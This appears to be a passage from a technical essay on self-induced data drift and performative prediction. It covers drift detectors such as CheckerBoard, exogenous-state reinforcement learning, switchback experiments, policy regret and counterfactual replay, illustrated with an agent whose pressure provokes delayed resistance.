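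The outside component can make retraining more reliable. Suppose a park predicts how many visits an average household will make next month, and each month it replaces the prediction with last month's average. Households that read the prediction want to avoid crowds, so they make 1.2 fewer visits for each extra visit in it. If every household reads it, an error of 1 visit becomes an error of 1.2 in the other direction, then 1.44, and the predictions swing ever more wildly. If half the households never read it, the same error shrinks to 0.6, then 0.36. In general, Lee and Zrnic require

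ε < γ / ((1 − α_min)·β)

where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round. With α_min at zero, this is the earlier condition. As it approaches 1, the condition allows feedback of almost any strength.

Even if retraining keeps up, the target may move. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparison sequence. Stability regret compares the learner with the stable point of each round, and optimality regret compares it with the optimal point of each round. When the condition above holds and the performative risk never changes too steeply, the stability regret of retraining is at most

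K/(1 − c) × (starting distance + path length)

K is a constant, c is (1 − α_min)·εβ/γ, and the path length is the total distance the stable point moves. If the outside component and its share stay the same, the stable point does not move, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs. Each time the outside component jumps, the bound grows.

Getting close to the optimum requires experiments. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different models at once, for instance one to each half of the population, and moves towards the better one. If the performative risk is convex, the optimality regret for a model with d parameters over T rounds grows no faster than d√T × (1 + path length). The regret per round then shrinks towards zero only if the path length grows more slowly than √T. The two halves also have to react separately, because comparing them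 can miss a market-wide reaction, as the previous section showed.

Plain retraining fits a new model to the latest data without using α_t, the outside share. It works the same way whether that share is 5% or 95%, so a learner can track a mixture for years without finding out how much of the drift is its own. One of the paper's gradient methods uses α_t to set its step size, but someone has to supply the value. The learner can't work out the share afterwards from its records either, because setting α_t to 1 and letting P_t be whatever it observed in round t would explain any possible record.

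An agent can have low stability regret while following a self-defeating strategy. The running example adds outside change instead of mixing it in, but both kinds of regret still apply. The stable point stays at 10 however u changes, so an agent that has reached it adds no further stability regret, while its optimality regret rises by 4 every week.

Lee and Zrnic tested several retraining methods on credit-card records of 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who adjusted some of their details to improve their scores. The methods did better with a quickly falling outside share when the outside component changed at random each round, and with a high outside share when that component stayed fixed. Both results agree with the theory, but the experiment measured only how well a learner tracks the stable points, not whether it could recover the outside share.

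### What ordinary drift detectors miss

Operators of prediction software often run a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the incoming data or the model's errors change more than chance would explain. The alarm does not identify the cause of the change.

Drifts with different causes can look identical in the data, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. Two of their medical examples make a useful pair. Patients who keep taking a drug may become resistant to it, which is self-induced from the prescriber's point of view. Alternatively, the disease may become more severe among new patients, and the sickest patients are both more likely to receive the drug and less likely to recover. Recovery among treated patients falls in either case. If nobody recorded severity, observational data can't show whether the drug itself has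 become less effective. (Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous drift" for any change in how one variable in a causal model affects another, whoever or whatever caused it, so their term doesn't mean self-induced.)

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that the same shift in the data can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce each kind of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much it harms the model. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their estimates. They didn't try to separate out drift caused by the model itself.

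Adding more detectors doesn't help if each one works alone. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two monitors. Under one cause, both alarms sound or neither does, with equal probability. Under another, exactly one sounds. Each alarm sounds half the time in both cases, so the operator can distinguish the causes only by looking at the two alarms together.

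### How CheckerBoard detection works

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard detection, a method designed specifically to detect self-induced drift. The method changes the predictions on a schedule and looks for changes in the data that follow the same schedule.

If CheckerBoard were applied to a spam filter, its first stage would ignore the messages' content and label short ones as spam and long ones as genuine. It would swap the labels after a fixed number of messages, called the trial length, and keep swapping them at that interval until the test ended. On a chart of message length against time, the labels would form a checkerboard.

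In the second stage, the software compares the first cases in each trial with the last, usually 100 of each. For each class, it separately calculates how much more or less common the correctly labelled and wrongly labelled cases became during the trial. If spammers stop sending the kinds of message that the filter catches, short spam will become rarer in trials that label short messages as spam, but not in the others.

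The third stage is a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks. It checks whether the changes among correctly labelled cases differ from those among wrongly labelled ones by more than chance would explain. Gower-Winter and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.01 as a detection.

An outside trend towards shorter messages affects trials under both labellings, so over many trials its effects should roughly cancel. But the swaps follow a regular schedule, so an outside cycle exactly two trials long could look like a reaction. Swapping the labels by coin toss would remove this risk.

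### How well it works on artificial data

Gower-Winter and colleagues generated artificial streams of 100,000 cases, usually divided into 100 trials. Each case came from a cluster. Whenever the prediction for a case matched a chosen target, the generator made that case's cluster slightly more or less likely to supply future cases. The size of this adjustment, σ, set the strength of the self-induced drift. They repeated most settings 50 times.

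Two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM, were compared with CheckerBoard. ADWIN monitors the data, DDM monitors the model's error rate, and both need a predictive model to run alongside. With a model that guessed at random, neither detected drift reliably, since random guesses didn't push the data in any direction. With a model that always predicted one class above zero and the other below it, ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest drift and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM failed in every case because the feedback made the model's predictions come true, which kept its error rate from rising.

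ADWIN's success doesn't show that it can distinguish self-induced drift from outside drift. These streams contained no outside drift, so every alarm on a drifting stream was an alarm about self-induced drift. In a stream with both kinds, ADWIN would react to either.

CheckerBoard handled outside drift fairly well. In one set of runs, all the clusters jumped to new positions at intervals. The detector seldom raised false alarms. Its detection rate fell moderately as the jumps became more frequent, then sharply once they came more often than the label swaps. Slow movement of the clusters did little harm in the main runs, but Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it could. If a cluster drifts from one square into the next before a trial ends, the detector may report the movement as a reaction, or miss a real reaction that the movement hides.

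Each trial therefore has to be short compared with the time outside changes take, but long enough for a reaction to develop. Longer trials did detect more. Delayed resistance can make it impossible to meet both requirements. If the agent in the running example alternated four weeks of high pressure with four weeks of low pressure, most of the resistance to each high-pressure period would come during the low-pressure period that followed. Average resistance would be 0.8 higher in the low-pressure weeks for every unit of difference in pressure, and the agent would conclude that pressure reduces resistance.

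Most of the experiments used self-fulfilling feedback. The runs closest to resistance used the self-negating kind, which Gower-Winter and colleagues call self-defeating. (Here the term describes a prediction, and doesn't mean that a strategy leaves the agent worse off.)

| Strength of self-induced drift, σ | Share of runs with a detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |
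| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |

The detector found strong effects almost every time and moderate ones half the time. It raised fewer alarms for the weakest effects than when there was no effect, so an alarm is not evidence of an effect that weak.

The first row shows too many false alarms. A test at the 1% level should raise one in about 100 runs, but this test did so in five out of 50. Across all the experiments, the false-detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising and add that often only one of the two classes set off the false alarm. Testing two classes could raise the rate to 2% at most, so it explains little of the excess. The test may also raise too many false alarms because its two samples aren't independent. When the share of correct labels in a window rises, the share of wrong labels falls by the same amount. Treating two such samples as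 independent raises a nominal 1% false-alarm rate to about 7%.

A false-alarm rate of 20% would seriously weaken the conclusion that a system caused some of its own drift. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems do cause some of their own drift, and the detector finds all of them. It would also flag 16 of the other 80, so only about 56% of its alarms would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about 96% of its alarms would be correct.

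### Detection has to come before the system settles

An operator would want to keep most cases under the normal model and give only some to CheckerBoard. When the normal model guessed at random, it could handle up to 75% of the cases before detection suffered much. When the normal model was the one with the cut-off at zero, detection fell from 100% of runs when it handled no cases to 58% when it handled a quarter of them and 4% when it handled half.

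That model was causing drift of its own. Soon almost all the cases above zero belonged to one class and almost all those below zero to the other, and then the data stopped changing. The system had reached a stable state like the agent's at a pressure of 10, and Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that detection has to come before the system reaches that state. Using narrower squares, so that some of CheckerBoard's labels always contradicted the model, made the system take longer to settle. Detection returned to 100% when the model handled a quarter of the cases, but reached only 12% when it handled half. The researchers also suggest giving CheckerBoard every case at first and gradually handing cases over to the model.

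New software can follow this advice more easily than an organisation that has pressed hard for ten years. The organisation may have to disturb its settled state to learn anything. In the running example, probes around a pressure of 10 would still reveal the effect.

No test so far shows that CheckerBoard works on a live system. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications at all but the weakest setting, but it failed completely on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The same generator as before produced the reactions, so these results are little evidence of how real borrowers or fraudsters behave. Using the method on a live system also means deliberately misclassifying some people, which Gower-Winter and colleagues accept may be infeasible or unethical.

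Real tests were still lacking in 2026, when Gower-Winter and Krempl had to use data from an online shop in place of a dataset with known performative effects. Darbari and colleagues, most of whom work at Nokia, write about networks run by AI agents whose actions change the logs and documents that later versions learn from. They propose public benchmarks that would record both the true cause of each change and what would have happened without it. Their only evidence so far from a working system is one internal comparison, in which a stricter release check on one component lowered graded quality from 2.78 to 2.60. They withhold the details, and the comparison doesn't separate self-induced drift from outside drift.

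### Dividing the environment into two parts

Instead of testing for drift after it appears, an agent can try to separate in advance what it can influence from what it can't. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that observes a state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. They split the state into an outside part x and a remaining part e, such that

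P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

Suppose the state has two parts, x and e, where the next value of x depends only on its current value and the next value of e may depend on everything, including the action a. If the reward is also the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that may depend on everything, the agent can ignore the first part when choosing actions, because its actions can't affect that part. Dietterich and colleagues prove that the best policy for the second part of the reward is also the best policy for the whole problem.

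The running example has this form if the agent's actions don't affect u. The outside reward is −u, and everything else depends on the agent's present and past pressure, so the agent can choose the right pressure without predicting u.

Dietterich and colleagues use recorded transitions to estimate the split between what the agent affects and what it doesn't when nobody knows it in advance. Their algorithms search for combinations of variables whose next values, given their current values, have almost no correlation with the agent's action or the rest of the state. A regression then estimates how much of the reward these variables explain, and the agent learns from the remainder. They tried this in a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells, where the number of users has a large effect on service whatever the operator does. The agent took 165 steps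 to learn with the split. Without it, the agent had made 73% of the improvement by that point and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

Removing the outside reward doesn't always reduce the noise. If outside rewards tend to be high when the agent's own rewards are low, the two partly cancel, and removing the outside reward leaves a more variable signal. Dietterich and colleagues built a task like this and found that learning with the true split between the two was slower.

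### What breaks the division

The division depends on the agent having no influence on x, which later work usually assumes. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the typical example of a shop that decides how much stock to hold while demand evolves independently of its decisions. But customers who repeatedly find the shelves empty may start going elsewhere. Demand then depends on past stock levels, and a shop that relies on the assumption will attribute the lost customers to changes in the market.

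*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar division and reports tests on several toy problems and one real-world application. It describes exploring for links between actions and outside signals as pointless, because by definition there are none. That advice is sound if the division is right, but an agent that follows it skips the exploration that would expose a wrong division.

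An agent can estimate the division from data instead of assuming it, but the estimate can be wrong when actions take effect after a delay. Dietterich and colleagues' algorithm looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent in the running example varies its pressure independently each week and records only current resistance as its state. This week's pressure has no effect on next week's resistance, so the algorithm would classify resistance as outside change. The regression would then remove the effect of resistance from the reward, leaving only the immediate gain, and the agent would raise its pressure to 10. Adding the last six weeks of pressure to the state would prevent the error, as with the critic in the section on credit assignment, but the agent would have to know roughly how long the lag is.

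Weak, scattered reactions can escape too, because the algorithms ignore any dependence below a threshold, set at 0.05 in the experiments.

The data must also contain enough variation in the agent's behaviour. If the records begin after the agent has settled at a pressure of 10, its action never varies, so nothing in them can correlate with it. All 14 units of self-induced resistance would look like part of the outside world. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how an agent should explore to learn the division.

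## When the environment is slow, remembers or anticipates

An agent that has settled at a pressure of 10 has to vary its pressure to learn anything. In a slow environment, it also has to hold each new level until the reaction arrives, so a simple test can take decades.

### How long a test has to last

Suppose the agent in the running example divides its time into 12-week blocks. At the start of each block it tosses a coin to decide whether to keep its pressure half a unit above or half a unit below its usual level until the block ends. As before, it discards the measurements from the first six weeks, when resistance from the previous block is still arriving, and averages those from the other six.

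The earlier figure of 64 periods assumed one measurement per period. The number of blocks the agent needs depends on how long outside changes last. If u varies independently from week to week, averaging over a six-week block divides its variance by six, so the agent needs about 11 blocks (64/6). If u keeps the same value throughout a block, averaging doesn't reduce its variance, and the agent needs all 64.

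| Outside change | To show that pressure causes resistance | To show that resistance exceeds the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from week to week | 11 blocks (132 weeks) | 131 blocks (30 years) |
| Half its variance lasts through the block | 38 blocks (456 weeks) | 458 blocks (106 years) |
| Constant within each block | 64 blocks (768 weeks) | 784 blocks (181 years) |

The figure of 11 is slightly too low, because 11 coin tosses could easily split eight to three and the agent has to estimate the spread of outside change from the same few blocks.

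The agent can find out which row applies before it starts. While its pressure is steady, the resistance it causes is constant, so any change in resistance comes from outside. If those changes are independent from week to week, long blocks are efficient, because six weeks of every block are unusable regardless of its length. If the changes are slow, short blocks are better. Seven-week blocks, with one usable week in each, would take 448 weeks in either case.

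### Switching a whole system back and forth

Experimenters call this design a switchback. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces it to studies around 1940 that alternated dairy cows' diets and measured their milk. Ride-hailing companies now use it to test new fares on a whole city at once, so that drivers on different fares don't affect one another.

The design's weakness is carry-over, the effect of earlier treatments on later results. Hu and Wager compare a crude dispatching rule, which always sends the nearest driver, with a better one that keeps drivers where customers will soon need them. Just after a switch to the crude rule, the drivers are still well placed, so the crude rule looks better than it is. High pressure also looks better than it is just after a period of restraint.

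In the running example, carry-over is enough to reverse the agent's conclusion. If the agent kept the data from all 12 weeks of each block, its estimate of the resistance per unit of pressure would average 0.83 instead of 1.4, and it would conclude that pressure is worth applying. If it also alternated strictly between high and low pressure instead of tossing a coin, the estimate would fall to 0.27, because much of the resistance to each high-pressure block would occur during the low-pressure block that followed.

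Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out when to toss the coin if carry-over lasts at most m periods. Their estimate uses a period only if the treatment has stayed the same for that period and the m before it. Tossing more often therefore leaves fewer usable periods but allows more independent comparisons. The design that minimises the worst-case error tosses a fair coin every m periods, except that the first and last blocks last 2m. For the running example, that means a toss every six weeks after an opening block of 12. Two tosses in a row agree half the time, so about half the weeks are usable, as with the 12-week blocks.

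The agent has to choose m, the number of periods it assumes an effect carries over, before it knows the true number. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a treatment with a total effect of 3 and a carry-over of two periods. Assuming three periods still gave the right answer on average, but raised the variance from about 8 to 12. Assuming one period gave an estimate of 2 instead of 3. It's therefore safer to overestimate the carry-over than to underestimate it.

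They also propose checking the choice of lag by running two experiments with different assumed lags and seeing whether the results differ. This check can fail when the reaction is delayed. In the running example, the resistance starts only in the fourth week, so experiments that assumed lags of one week and two weeks would give almost the same result, a gain of 1 per unit of pressure. The longer lag must include some of the reaction for the check to work.

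Hu and Wager assume only that carry-over fades at a steady rate or faster, not that it ends by a fixed time. If no periods are discarded, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding the periods just after each switch reduces that to a little over four times as long.

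An agent with several separate environments can save time by testing in all of them at once, as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes. Eleven towns could supply 11 blocks in 12 weeks. But the comparison would miss any reaction that spread from one town to the others, so the agent would lose the main advantage of switching everything together.

### Regret that counts the reaction

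Even with good data, an agent can judge itself by a measure that ignores the resistance it causes. Research on learning algorithms usually measures regret by comparing the learner's total loss with the loss of the best fixed action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the standard definition holds the environment's reactions fixed while it swaps the learner's actions. It describes an impossible situation in which the environment responds to what the learner really did while the learner secretly does something else. They define policy regret to remove this flaw:

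policy regret = loss from the actions taken − loss if the learner had taken the best alternative action from the start, with the environment reacting to that instead

In the running example, the agent's stable point is a pressure of 10. At that pressure it has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 4 a week, as found earlier.

Ordinary regret also penalises the best strategy, which is never to press. An agent that follows it has an ordinary regret of 10 a week, because a pressure of 10 would have earned 10 more if nobody had reacted. If an agent's average pressure over a long period is A, its ordinary regret is 10 − A a week and its policy regret is 0.4A, so it can't make both small.

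An agent that does well by the ordinary measure is therefore heading for the worst outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general result: if a learner's average ordinary regret shrinks to zero, a random mixture of the models it has used becomes performatively stable, however the population responds. They present this as good news, because it explains why common training methods don't usually set off runaway feedback. In one of their examples the stable mixture is also optimal, but in the running example it is a pressure of 10, the worst outcome.

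### An environment that never forgets

Arora and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Any learner with at least two possible actions chooses its first action before it has learned anything, so it takes some action y first with a probability p above zero.

Now suppose the environment imposes no loss in the first round. In every later round it imposes a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y and no loss otherwise, whatever the learner does after the first round. The learner's ordinary regret is always zero, because its action in a given round never affects that round's loss. But if p is the probability that its first action is y, its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), and it would have lost nothing by taking some other action from the start. Its policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. For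 a learner that picks its first action by tossing a coin, that is about 500 after 1,000 rounds.

The environment in the proof is tailored to the learner, so the proof shows only that each learner fails in some environment. A learner that never starts with y would do perfectly in this one but fail in another. Real reactions rarely depend forever on a single act, but some come close. If a company breaks a strike in its first year, the union may still distrust it 20 years later, however the company has behaved since.

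### What limited memory makes possible

The outlook improves if the environment reacts only to the current action and the last m. Arora and colleagues take any learner with low ordinary regret and make it hold each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is longer than m. At the end of the batch the learner receives the average loss and chooses again. If R(J) is the most ordinary regret the original learner can have over J rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the new learner's policy regret is at most

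τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the loss from learning only once per batch. The middle term covers the rounds at the start of each batch when the environment is still reacting to the previous action, and the last covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the middle term but slow the learning.

In the k-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among k options and sees only the result of its choice. Ordinary regret can then grow as slowly as the square root of T, the number of rounds. The best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). Regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but halving its guaranteed upper bound takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret. Dekel and colleagues later proved that no method can improve on the T^(2/3) rate.

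The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For an agent choosing between two levels of pressure in an environment with a six-week memory, the main term of the bound is about 14.9·T^(2/3). That stays above T, the most the agent could lose, for the first 3,300 weeks, or about 64 years. An agent may well learn sooner, since the bound covers the worst case. If it knows the memory length m, it can ignore the first m rounds of each batch, just as a switchback discards the weeks after a switch.

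Much of the resistance an agent meets comes from people who are pursuing their own goals and aren't trying to maximise its regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies two players who both learn as they go. It shows that in some environments, as in the running example, low regret by either measure guarantees high regret by the other. It also proves that this conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that a few changed moves by one player hardly alter what the other does. Several standard algorithms meet these conditions.

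This is less reassuring than it sounds for an agent worried about slow resistance, because the 2018 definition of policy regret changes only the player's last m moves, and the result needs m to be small compared with the square root of the game's length. Suppose two shops set prices with such algorithms. If one had charged more for the past month, its rival would have barely reacted, and the theorem accounts for that reaction. It doesn't account for the possibility that, if the shop had charged more for five years, its rival would have raised its own prices too and both would have earned more.

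### Reactions that build up gradually

The original theory of performative prediction assumes that the population reacts fully and at once to whatever model is in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one version, several groups respond to the model after different delays, much as resistance in the running example arrives after four, five and six weeks. In another, the population moves a fixed fraction δ of the remaining distance towards its final response in each round:

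new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × final response to the current model

A gradual reaction like this never completely ends, so discarding six weeks doesn't remove all of the carry-over. Suppose resistance moves gradually towards 1.4 per unit of pressure, and the agent again uses 12-week blocks and keeps the last six weeks. If resistance covers a fifth of the remaining distance each week, the estimate averages 1.22, which is too low but still correctly above 1. If it covers only a twentieth, the estimate is 0.54 and the agent wrongly concludes that pressure helps. The agent could detect the error only by noticing that resistance was still rising at the end of the high blocks.

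Memory can also turn a moderate reaction into an unstable one. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1, plus ε times the last outcome, plus ε times the current prediction. If ε is 0.6 and the term for the last outcome is removed, repeated retraining settles at 2.5. With that term included, each retraining changes the prediction by 1.2 times as much as the one before, and the predictions grow without limit. Raising the prediction by one unit adds only 0.6 to the next outcome, but the increase builds up to 1.5 if the prediction is held there, so a test that stopped after one round would miss more than half of the effect.

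Brown and colleagues found that an institution doesn't have to wait for the population to settle before each retraining, as long as the reactions are weak enough. In simulations with credit records and three groups of borrowers, retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than waiting, though it took more retraining. But an agent that wants to know how much resistance it causes, rather than to reach a stable point, still has to wait, because it can only measure reactions that have already happened.

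Brown and colleagues compare strategies by their long-run loss, the loss a model would have after the population had fully adjusted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition covers only strategies that keep a single model in place. An agent might do better by pressing briefly and easing off before people organise, and comparing steady levels of pressure would never reveal this. Brown and colleagues also concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that the population's response follows a fixed rule.

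### Reactions that cannot be undone

These positive results all assume that the effects of the past eventually fade. Hu and Wager assume that the effects of early actions don't persist or accumulate. Brown and colleagues assume that a population facing the same model for long enough ends up in the same state wherever it started. Arora, Dekel and Tewari cite a related proof by Ryabko and Hutter that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes.

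When recovery isn't possible, the test itself may cause lasting damage. Suppose that in the running example any pressure above 8.2 leads the agent's opponents to found a permanent organisation, which adds 3 to resistance every week from then on. The agent usually applies a pressure of 8, but for the test it starts tossing its coin to choose between 7.5 and 8.5. The first time the coin lands heads, the agent applies 8.5 and its opponents found the organisation.

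If that happens in the first block, every block in the test includes the extra 3, and it cancels out when the agent compares high blocks with low ones. The agent correctly estimates the ordinary reaction at 1.4 per unit but attributes the rest, including the extra 3, to outside change. It might notice that resistance rose when the test began, but a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the test caused the rise. If the agent then cuts its pressure to zero, it gains 3.2 a week from the cut and loses 3 a week to the organisation the test created.

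An agent that suspects such a threshold can test downwards instead. Tossing a coin to choose between 7 and 8 is as informative as tossing one to choose between 7.5 and 8.5, and it never takes the pressure above its usual level. But testing downwards isn't always safe either. A government that relaxes censorship for 12 weeks may not be able to restore it, because people will have used the time to meet and organise. The agent has to decide which direction is safer before it has tested either, so it has to rely on other people's experience or on a model.

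### Resistance to what people expect

Tenants who hear that their landlord plans a large rent increase may form a union before he raises the rent. The resistance then comes before the action that provoked it. An analyst looking at the dates might conclude that the landlord raised rents in response to the union.

For switchback experiments, Bojinov and colleagues assume that results in one period don't depend on treatments in later periods. They argue that the design ensures this because a passenger doesn't know what the fare will be in the next hour. A secret coin toss does prevent people from reacting early to a particular block, but they can still react to their general idea of how the agent behaves.

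Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, some drivers will cut in front of them. Careful driving then takes longer than the experiment suggested and loses some of its safety advantage. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars. Here the reaction that the experiment misses makes restraint less effective, so an agent can't assume that such reactions always count against pressure.

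The same problem can make pressure look harmless. Suppose resistance in the running example depends on the average pressure people expect, not on what the agent does in a given week, and each unit of expected pressure adds 1.4 units of resistance. People expect a pressure of 8, and the agent tosses its coin to choose between 7.5 and 8.5. Resistance is the same after heads and tails, so the agent concludes that it causes none, although 11.2 units would disappear if everyone came to expect no pressure.

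Bell and colleagues study what learning software does in such environments. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money only if he expects the player to leave a smaller prize alone. To apply the puzzle to pressure, let q be the probability that the agent holds back, and suppose others know q. Holding back earns 10q on average, and pressing earns 10q + 5. For any given q, pressing earns 5 more, and any randomised comparison of the two actions will confirm this. Yet an agent that always holds back earns 10, while one that always presses earns 5.

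Bell and colleagues prove that a common type of learner, which estimates the value of each action and increasingly picks the highest, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available when others expect that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this example is always to press, so if the learner settles, it earns half of what it could. In other environments such learners never settle, and in some they find the best policy. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations depend only partly on what others expect.

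Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, go further by letting the environment run a copy of the agent to see what it would do. In one task, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. When there's no button, the agent loses 1 if its copy would have pushed a button had there been one, and gains 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. Most of the punishment came on turns with no button, so a record of actions and rewards gave little evidence that pushing caused the losses.

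This is a constructed example, and few opponents can run a copy of the agent they face. Most people base their expectations on what an agent has done before, so their anticipation is a slow reaction to past behaviour, and long enough blocks will reveal it. If a reputation takes a year to change, the agent might need two-year blocks. If outside changes last as long as a block, it might need 64 blocks, which would take 128 years. When expectations come from a leaked plan or a public statement, even long blocks may not be enough, because people may keep believing what they heard whatever the agent does. The agent could then vary what it announces, for example by telling randomly chosen towns about a planned change at different times and seeing where resistance begins.

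### Opponents who recognise a test

Opponents who know that the agent is testing have a reason to influence the result. Suppose the true reaction is 0.6 per unit of pressure, so the agent gains by pressing. If the opponents double their resistance to the extra pressure during the test, the agent measures 1.2 and withdraws. A few months of extra effort then free them from the pressure for good. A rival who would benefit from the agent's overreach could instead stay quiet until the test is over. Both tactics are harder to sustain during a longer test, which is another reason to distrust short ones.

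An agent that adapts by a known rule is also vulnerable after the test. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent who copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. The algorithm keeps moving away from the action it is most likely to choose, ends up choosing every action equally often, and goes on losing at a steady rate. If it had stuck to any one action, the probability of that action in the opponent's copy would have fallen, and the losses would have faded. Every action seems to meet resistance, but the resistance is a response to the algorithm's switching.

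The agent can make a test harder to recognise by constantly varying its pressure slightly at random. No period then stands out as a test, so opponents can't save their effort for test periods. But these hidden variations only show how people respond to what the agent does. To learn how people respond to what they expect, the agent has to change its policy visibly and keep the change up long enough for them to believe it. Opponents can recognise this kind of test most easily.

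## Estimating with a model what would have happened otherwise

When a test would take decades, alert opponents or do lasting harm, an agent can instead try to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. It first models how its environment responds to its actions, then uses the model and the record of what happened to infer the outside conditions. It then simulates the same period with those conditions and a different action, and compares the result with what actually happened.

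### Replaying one week

Suppose that in week 30 the agent in the running example applies a pressure of 8 and gets a result of 4.2, having applied pressures of 9, 6 and 8 in weeks 24, 25 and 26. The resistance must be 10 + 8 − 4.2 = 13.8. If the agent knows the three coefficients, it can calculate that its own earlier pressure caused 0.5 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 10.3 of this, which leaves 3.5 for outside change. It can then recalculate the week as if it had held its pressure at 4 all along.

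| | What happened | Replay at a steady 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure this week | 8 | 4 |
| Resistance from earlier pressure | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Outside change | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total resistance | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| Result | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Compared with holding the pressure steady at 4, the agent's actions caused 4.7 units of the resistance and made its result 0.7 worse. The replay has to change the pressure in the earlier weeks as well, because changing it only in week 30 would leave resistance at 13.8 and lower the result to 0.2.

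Outside change is the same in both columns and cancels out, as in the credit methods that reuse the same luck. The figure of 4.7 therefore depends only on past pressure and the three coefficients, not on this week's result, though the result would matter if people reacted more strongly to pressure in bad times. Uncertainty about the coefficients makes the answer uncertain too. A 64-period test could leave the agent knowing only that the coefficients sum to between 0.4 and 2.4. A replay that cut a steady pressure of 8 to 4 would then remove between 1.6 and 9.6 units of resistance.

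### Learning the response without randomising

The agent still needs data from which to learn the coefficients. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when a predictor's ordinary records are enough to learn how its predictions affect outcomes. One of their examples is the lender whose forecasts of default help cause defaults. They train a second model to forecast the outcome from the borrower's features and the lender's prediction. If this model learns the true relationship, the lender can use it to estimate what would happen under a new predictor before deploying it.

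The method fails if the lender calculates every prediction from the features by a fixed rule and the analyst knows nothing else. Suppose each unit of a feature x raises the outcome by 2, the prediction is always 3x, and each unit of the prediction raises the outcome by 0.5. The outcome in the records is then always 3.5x, as it would be if each unit of the feature raised the outcome by 3.5 and the prediction had no effect.

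Random variation in the predictions solves this problem for the same reason that probes do. Some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy, so their records may contain the necessary variation.

A curved prediction rule can also help separate the prediction's effect from the feature's own effect. Suppose the prediction is 3x + x² and the outcome is 3.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the feature's own effect is linear can attribute the x² term in the outcome to the prediction, and so recover the prediction's effect of 0.5 per unit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be useful because modern predictors are often more complex than the relationships they describe. But the records can't confirm that the feature's own effect is linear, because a curved effect could produce the same records even if the predictions had no effect.

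When predictions fall into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", the analyst can compare people just above and just below the cut-off, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlets in Vietnam. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the analyst must assume that a refusal has the same effect on everyone.

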